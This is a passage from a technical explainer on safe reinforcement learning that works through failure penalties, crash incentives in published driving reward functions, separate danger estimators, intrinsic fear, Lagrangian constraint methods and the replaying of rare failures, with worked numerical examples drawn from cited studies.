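Larger penalties slowed convergence in the lava grid, but in another experiment they made agents safe sooner. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) trained a simulated two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah to run fast while keeping one part of its body within a set height range. During training, a backup controller took over when the agent proposed an action that looked too risky. The agent received a penalty for the proposal, and the learning algorithm treated the episode as ending there. After training, the agent ran without the backup.

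Wagener and colleagues varied this penalty with two kinds of intervention, one that looked a single step ahead and one that planned 16 steps ahead. With both, agents trained with larger penalties became safe earlier and were safer without the backup, but they ran more slowly.

The lava grid experiment measures how long the whole policy takes to converge, while the Half-Cheetah experiment measures how soon the agent stops doing dangerous things. A larger penalty can delay convergence and still make the same learner stop dangerous behavior sooner. The earlier action that always fails is an example, with a starting estimate of 0, α = 0.1 and a detour worth −20 as the alternative.

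| Penalty | Failures before the agent prefers the alternative | Visits until the estimate is within 1 of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 66 |

An agent can incur the backup penalty many times without a real failure, so it gets plenty of evidence early. In the lava grid, the agent receives the penalty only when it fails. Random slips make the outcomes there noisy, and a larger penalty increases that noise.

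The Half-Cheetah results also show that the required penalty depends on whether the agent can avoid triggering the backup. If every situation offers at least one action that doesn't trigger it, any penalty above zero makes the best policy avoid the backup. The agent loses nothing by switching to such an action, because ordinary rewards in this analysis are never negative. With the 16-step planner, a small penalty was enough. With the one-step check, the agent needed a relatively large penalty, probably because by the time the check detected a problem, no action could prevent it. At a penalty of 0.1, agents trained with the one-step check broke no safety limits during training but were consistently unsafe afterwards.

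If the agent can reach states from which failure is unavoidable, the required penalty has no general upper limit. Suppose the only path with any reward gives a reward of 1 at the start and leads, T steps later, to an unavoidable penalty of size L. The agent takes this path if 1 − γᵀL is positive, so L must exceed 1/γᵀ to deter it. For γ = 0.99, this threshold is about 152 at T = 500 and about 23,000 at T = 1,000. Thomas and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that once failure is unavoidable, it happens within H steps. Wagener and colleagues warn that extremely large penalties can make the estimates of returns and gradients very noisy.

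They also prove bounds that show the trade-off. Suppose training produces a policy whose total reward, including intervention penalties, is within e of the best possible. Without the backup, its probability of failure exceeds the probability with the backup by at most e/L. Compared with any other policy, it loses at most

(L + 1/(1 − γ))P + e

in reward, where P is the probability that the backup would have interrupted the other policy. (Both probabilities are discounted, so early events count more.) With rewards from 0 to 1, γ = 0.99, e = 1 and P = 0.01, increasing L from 10 to 100 cuts the extra risk from at most 10% to at most 1%, while the possible loss rises from 2.1 to 3. These figures hold e fixed, but a larger penalty may make it harder to get that close to the best policy.

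### The crash rates that published penalties allow

Published failure penalties are often far too small for their tasks. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving and examined ten of them in detail. For nine of the ten, they could compare the total undiscounted reward of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with that of a car that stays parked.

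Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher total, though one of the seven came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The function published with the driving simulator CARLA gave 1 point for each metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 for a collision with total damage. Driving 500 metres and then crashing earned about 501 points, while staying parked earned 0. Another function deducted 100 points for hitting a vehicle but gave 60 points for every tenth of a second at 60 km/h, so the car could offset the collision penalty in under 0.2 seconds.

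For the remaining two, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have equal expected reward.

| | Crossing an intersection | Driving through a crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed length of a trip | 20 m | 40 m |
| Total for a successful trip | 0.8 | −31.4 |
| Total for staying parked | −1 | −120 |
| Total for a crash halfway | −10.1 | −2,342 |
| Share of trips that may end in a crash | 16.5% | 3.8% |
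| Distance per crash | 0.11 km | 1.02 km |

(For the crowd task, they print −515.71 as the crash total, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, which also matches their final result.)

None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even the strictest, from the crowd task, would favour driving that crashed about 2,000 times as often per kilometre as a rough estimate for such a driver.

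In the crowd task, a successful trip is worth about 88.6 points more than staying parked. Matching the drunk teenager's crash rate means crashing about once per 2,000 km, or once per 50,000 trips of 40 metres. By the rule for pL and g, the penalty would then have to make a crash worth about 50,000 × 88.6, or 4.4 million, points less than staying parked, compared with about 2,200 points less at present. If a Q-learner had to estimate the value of setting off to within a tenth of the 88.6-point gain, its learning rate could be at most 0.02/50,000, or 0.0000004.

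Designers may choose small penalties partly because severe ones can make learning difficult. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the agent learned satisfactory behaviour. An agent that drives poorly can correctly learn from a severe penalty that it is not yet safe enough to drive, and may then stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. For a linear Q-learner, raising the penalty would also require lowering the learning rate. Otherwise, each late crash would move the weights as far as if the penalty had been severe from the start.

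One proposal for choosing the penalty's true value is to express every outcome in money. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million when assessing small changes in risk. If a trip is worth $20 more than staying at home, the agent should then accept at most a 1 in 580,000 risk of causing a death.

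## Can the danger signal be kept apart from the task reward?

An agent can learn the task reward and the risk of failure separately, and combine them only when it chooses an action. Separation alone changes nothing if both learners are linear and use the same features and learning rate, because their estimates add up to exactly what one learner would have learned from the task reward and penalty together. It helps if the danger learner has better features, a slower learning rate or more examples of failure, or if the penalty has to change during or after training.

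### Two estimates

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, object that a large negative reward for failure does not show how likely failure is. Their agent therefore runs two learners. One learns the Q-value of the task reward alone. The other receives a signal f, which is 1 on a step that ends in failure and 0 on every other step, and learns the danger D(s,a). Without discounting, D is the probability that the agent will eventually fail. The agent then takes the action with the highest

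Q(s,a) − L·D(s,a)

The user sets a limit on the risk instead of choosing L. The algorithm starts by minimising danger alone, then gradually increases the weight on the task reward until the risk in some state exceeds the limit. Geibel and Wysotzki tested it on a 6 × 6 grid in which 21% of moves went in the wrong direction and one of the two goals was beside the failure cells. They set the limit at a 13% risk of failure. The policy with the highest reward exceeded this limit in two cells, but the algorithm found a policy that stayed within it in every cell.

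### When two learners equal one

For a fixed policy, the two updates are

w_task ← w_task + α(r + γφ′·w_task − φ·w_task)φ

w_danger ← w_danger + α(f + γφ′·w_danger − φ·w_danger)φ

Let w = w_task − L·w_danger. Subtracting L times the second line from the first gives

w ← w + α(r − Lf + γφ′·w − φ·w)φ

This is the ordinary update for a learner that receives the penalty L on failure. If the weights match at the start, they match after every step and have the same noise. This also holds in Q-learning if both learners use the same next action, the one with the highest combined estimate. Geibel and Wysotzki define their updates this way and note that with equal discount factors, the best policies are the same as with a single negative reward for failure.

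If each learner instead picks its own best next action, the result can be too optimistic. Suppose one action is worth 10 with a danger of 0.1, and another is worth 0 with no danger. The task learner would pass back 10 and the danger learner 0, although no action offers both.

The fatal Pacman move shows the equivalence. The task weights start at 4.0 for food and −1.0 for ghosts, the danger weights start at zero, and α = 0.1. The task learner sees a final reward of 0 where it expected 1, so its weights become 3.95 and −1.1. The danger learner has an error of 1, so its weights become 0.05 and 0.1. With L = 500, the combined weights are

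food: 3.95 − 500 × 0.05 = −21.05

ghost: −1.1 − 500 × 0.1 = −51.1

A single learner reached these weights after the same death. The agent still avoids food, because the danger learner now assigns a 6% chance of death to the harmless move toward food.

A danger learner with only the ghost feature would learn something different. The table compares the two after the same death.

| Move | Task estimate | Danger, both features | Combined | Danger, ghost feature only | Combined |
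|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fatal move | 0.9 | 0.125 | −61.6 | 0.10 | −49.1 |
| Toward food, ghost far off | 3.8 | 0.06 | −26.2 | 0.01 | −1.2 |
| Away from food, ghost far off | 0.7 | 0.02 | −9.3 | 0.01 | −4.3 |

When the danger learner is given only the ghost feature, the agent strongly avoids the fatal move and still goes for food when the ghost is far off. But the designer has supplied the information that the ghost, not the food, causes the danger. If food tended to lie in dead ends, where ghosts can trap Pacman, this learner could not discover that going for food is risky.

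Separate learning rates also help, because only the danger learner needs a very low one. For a gain of 1 and a tolerated risk of 1 in 1,000, the earlier calculation required a rate of at most 0.00002. The task learner can keep α = 0.1 and remove 90% of a starting error in 22 visits instead of 115,000. But at the low rate, a danger estimate that starts at zero reaches only 2% of its true value in the first 1,000 visits, so the agent takes too many risks for a long time. Starting the estimate high instead may make the agent avoid the action permanently.

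The danger learner can also use a different loss. A logistic classifier passes the weighted sum through a curve that keeps the output between 0 and 1, so its error never exceeds 1. Unlike a clipped Q-learner, it still settles at the correct probability for an isolated action. If an action pays 1 with probability 0.99 and −1,000 otherwise, its danger is 0.01 and its task value is 0.99, so its combined value is 0.99 − 1,000 × 0.01 = −9.01. But when the agent chooses, it also multiplies any error in the danger estimate by 1,000.

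Separate estimates also let the designer change L without retraining. In the Pacman example with both features, lowering L below 79 would make the agent move toward food again. But the new combination is exact only for the behaviour under which the agent learned. A different L may also change later choices, and the agent then has to update its estimates for earlier states.

### Why a safe agent forgets

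An agent that has learned to avoid failure stops receiving examples of it. This does no harm in tabular Q-learning, because the value stored for the fatal action doesn't change. In linear Q-learning, updates from safe experience change weights that the fatal action's value also depends on, so the agent can forget that the action is dangerous.

Suppose the learner starts with the danger weights of 0.05 and 0.1 from above and predicts only whether the current move is fatal. As the agent repeats the harmless move toward food with the ghost far off, its danger estimate for that move falls from 0.06 to 0, and its estimate for the fatal move falls from 0.125 to 0.089. If the agent also makes safe moves with a different mix of food and ghost features, the only weights that fit all the safe moves are zero, so the danger estimate for the fatal move also falls to zero.

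Lipton, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, describe this cycle of failing, learning and forgetting, and point out that it affects linear learners as well as neural networks. In their simplest example, a game called *Adventure Seeker*, the player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each step moves the player about 0.01 left or right, with some random noise, and gives a reward equal to the position. Stepping off either end is fatal. The best policy is to climb to a certain height and turn back whenever the player goes above it. DQN quickly learned nearly this policy, then drifted to always moving right, and kept alternating between the two. Its death rate settled at a constant level despite further training.

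DQN trains on random samples from a replay buffer, a store of recent experiences. This delays forgetting but does not prevent it. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated cars on four parking tasks in turn, for 500,000 steps each. PPO, which discards its experience after each round of updates, forgot the first task soon after the switch to the second. SAC, with a buffer of a million steps, kept its skill at the first task until around step 1.25 million, by which time new data had replaced half of the examples from that task. When the tasks alternated at random, the agents learned all four about as well as they had learned each one alone.

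Another experiment used elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. By the end, PPO's success rate on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 90 percentage points without this penalty, and still fell by 76 with the best settings for it.

These were ordinary skills that the agents had practised hundreds of thousands of times. Failures disappear from a buffer more easily. If an agent fails once in 10,000 steps, a buffer of a million steps holds about 100 failures. A million steps after the agent stops failing, the buffer holds none.

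*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) combined changing tasks with safety limits. In one test, a simulated running robot had to stay below a speed limit while it lost and regained a leg every million steps. Existing methods generally failed to both stay within the safety limits and retain what they had learned under earlier conditions.

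### Intrinsic Fear

Lipton and colleagues proposed to keep the memory of failures in a separate model. Whenever the agent fails, the algorithm labels the last few states before the failure as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. The number of dangerous states is the fear radius. A classifier learns to tell the two groups apart, and half of its training examples always come from the list of dangerous states, so failures stay in its training data even after the agent stops failing. The Q-learner's target becomes

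r + max Q(s′,a′) − F·d(s′)

where d(s′) is the classifier's output, between 0 and 1, and F is the fear factor. On a failure, the target is r − F.

In *Adventure Seeker*, with a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent with Intrinsic Fear stopped dying within 14 runs. In *Cart-Pole*, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a plain DQN typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times. With a short fear radius, some agents with Intrinsic Fear failed only a few hundred times over millions of steps, but others did badly. The classifiers in the unsuccessful agents flagged danger exactly five moves before the fall, too late to recover, so Lipton and colleagues increased the radius to 20. Early episodes lasted fewer than 20 moves, so the classifier at first labelled every state dangerous and training diverged. Phasing in the fear factor over a million steps solved this.

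On three Atari games, agents with Intrinsic Fear earned more reward than DQN. In *Seaquest*, however, they died about as often.

These results don't show how much the classifier contributed. The plain DQN received no penalty for falling off the hill, while the other agent's target dropped by 40. A DQN with an ordinary penalty of 40 would have been a closer comparison. Intrinsic Fear keeps the danger separate only while estimating it. The fear then enters the Q-learner's target, so in a linear Q-learner it would change the same weights as the task reward. It would change them in several smaller steps, before the failure as well as at it, and near misses would change them too.

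Separate danger estimates also tend to be too low, as *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) shows. This happens because an agent that avoids danger picks actions whose danger it has underestimated. Suppose two actions each have a true danger of 0.10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.05 too high or too low. The lower estimate is 0.05 three times out of four and 0.15 otherwise, so it averages 0.075. With L = 1,000, the agent underestimates the expected penalty by 25 points on average.

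Their remedy is to store recent unsafe states and add an extra cost to states that resemble them. On eight simulated robot tasks, with six runs per method, this substantially reduced safety violations with similar or better returns. A fixed extra cost did not work as well. A fixed cost of 5 led to more violations than one of 3, so raising it did not reliably make the agent safer.

### A limit on cost and an adjustable penalty

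In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit on the average cost, such as the number of collisions per episode, and the agent maximises reward within that limit. The size of the penalty then adjusts itself during training. After each round, the algorithm updates it by

L ← max(0, L + η(measured cost − limit))

where η is a step size. L, which the literature calls the Lagrange multiplier, rises while the agent breaks the limit and falls while it stays below. *SGPC* describes the usual design: *SGPC* (2026) trains one network to predict reward and another to predict cost, and uses the multiplier to combine them when it updates the policy.

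The argument for a constraint is that some requirements should not be traded against reward. *Position* (2025) argues that a fixed penalty makes such a requirement a trade-off, but acknowledges that constrained training may oscillate or diverge. For example, suppose a risky action gains 1 and fails 1% of the time, and the limit is a failure rate of 0.5%. A greedy agent always takes the action if the multiplier L, which acts as the penalty per failure, is below 100, and never takes it if L is above 100. L therefore keeps crossing 100, and the agent alternates between breaking the limit and being too cautious. The best policy within the limit would take the action at random half the time.

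Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed such oscillations in most of the robot tasks they tried. They used PID control, a standard engineering method, to make the multiplier respond to the current violation and to how fast the cost is rising, as well as to the accumulated violations. Responding to the current violation reduced total violations in all four tasks they examined over a wide range of step sizes. They also kept separate estimates of reward and cost, because a single estimate of the combined reward would be out of date whenever the multiplier changed.

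A large multiplier L brings back the original problem. The policy update contains L times the cost term, so with L = 1,000 a failure can cause a very large change in the policy. Stooke and colleagues divide the whole update by 1 + L, as does *Lagrangian Methods* in the SafePO code library's documentation. This limits the size of the update, but the reward now has a weight of 1/1,001 and the cost a weight of 1,000/1,001. As with dividing all rewards by 500, the balance between reward and cost stays the same, and learning about the task slows down.

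Stooke and colleagues also tried rescaling the cost term so that both terms are equally strong at L = 1. Learning then looked nearly the same when they made the rewards ten times larger or smaller. The rescaling does not weaken the limit, because the multiplier rises until the measured cost meets the limit.

Rare failures make that compensation slow. Suppose an action gains 1 and fails once in 1,000 episodes, so L must reach 1,000 to deter the agent. Suppose also that the limit is one failure in 10,000 episodes. With η = 0.035, a common setting, the multiplier rises by an average of 0.035 × (0.001 − 0.0001) = 0.0000315 per update, so it takes about 32 million updates to reach 1,000. With η = 1,111, it takes about 1,000 updates. But if each update measures the cost over 100 episodes, about nine updates in ten include no failures, and each update that includes one raises L by 11.

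### A recent comparison of multipliers

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compares fixed multipliers with two automatic rules, the plain update above and PID control. The researchers used PPO on eight simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of 35 million steps for each setting and 2,480 runs in total. For the fixed multipliers, they tried 25 values between 0.1 and 10 and picked the one that best suited each cost limit. The table shows the number of tasks in which the average cost at the end of training was within the limit.

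| Cost limit | Best fixed multiplier | Plain update | PID control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter (10 or 25) | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Looser (25 or 400) | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

No method was consistently best, even within one task. When a robot had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 10, the plain update had a return of 6.6 and a cost of 9.1. PID control had a higher return, 22.3, but its cost was 27.5. When the limit was 25, all three methods exceeded it. Results also varied widely between runs, so a method that met the limit on average could still exceed it in a single run.

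PID control may have done poorly under strict limits partly because of its settings. Spoor and colleagues tested only one configuration, which weighted the current violation by 0.0001, while Stooke and colleagues used weights of 0.25 and 1. Both studies used tasks with frequent costs and limits of 10 or more per episode, and neither tested a failure that happens once in thousands of episodes.

### Replaying failures more often

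Instead of enlarging the penalty, a designer can replay stored failures more often. If the learner draws each failure k times as often as each ordinary outcome, the apparent probability of failure is

p′ = kp/(kp + 1 − p)

With p = 0.01 and k = 100, p′ is about 0.50. For an isolated action, this has much the same effect on decisions as multiplying the penalty by k. Suppose the penalty is only 10, but the agent replays failures 100 times as often. The risky action that otherwise pays 1 then has an estimate of

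0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 10 ≈ −4.53

The agent correctly prefers a safe action worth 0, as it would with a penalty of 1,000. But with that penalty, the risky action's true value is −9.01, so the agent would wrongly choose it over a safe action worth −6. Replaying failures more often shrinks both the influence of ordinary rewards and the estimate.

To correct this, the learner can keep the full penalty of 1,000 and multiply each replayed failure's update by 1/k. Failures then come 100 times as often, but each has a hundredth of the effect, so the fixed point returns to −9.01. On the fatal Pacman move, one replay at α = 0.1 would lower the food weight by 0.25 instead of 25, and ordinary rewards could restore it between replays. If the store holds failures in the right proportion, the standard deviation of the estimate for the isolated risky action falls from 22.8 to about 3.2 at the same learning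 rate.

That condition matters because replaying a failure adds no new evidence about how often failures happen. A store of 1,000 tries contains about ten failures, give or take three, and that variation alone makes the average uncertain by about 3 points.

The classifier in Intrinsic Fear has the same bias, since half of its training examples are dangerous states. If only 1% of all states are dangerous, it sees each dangerous state 99 times as often as it should, relative to safe ones. A state with a true danger of 1% then gets an output of 0.5, and a fear factor of 40 subtracts 20 points instead of 0.4. For an output of d, the corrected probability is

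d/(d + k(1 − d))

With d = 0.5 and k = 99, this gives 0.01. Lipton and colleagues use the uncorrected output, so their fear factor is not comparable to a penalty for failure.

They also tried replaying failures more often in an ordinary DQN, but it did not help. They suspect that the agent needs to learn about the danger zone that precedes a failure as well as the failure itself. Another possible reason in *Adventure Seeker* is that failure carried no penalty, so each replay taught the agent only that the episode had ended.

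### Labels and examples

All these methods need labelled failures. Labelling is easy in *Adventure Seeker* and *Cart-Pole* because every failure ends the episode. In the Atari games, Lipton and colleagues labelled each lost life as a failure. Real costs may be noisy, and Gao and colleagues suggest storing states by their expected future cost instead of a single observed cost.

Most of the methods also require failures to happen. Where failures are too expensive, as in driving, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing data and resampling it to match the situations the agent meets. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) trains a fear signal on a few short image sequences from another agent, so the learner can avoid some fatal states without having entered them. In the paper's simulated street, death ends the episode but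 carries no penalty.

Borrowed examples can show an agent what danger looks like, but not how likely it is. The agent needs that probability to choose between a risky gain and a safe alternative, and a record without failures is weak evidence about it. After 3,000 independent tries without a failure, the agent can rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 1 in a million, it needs about three million such tries.
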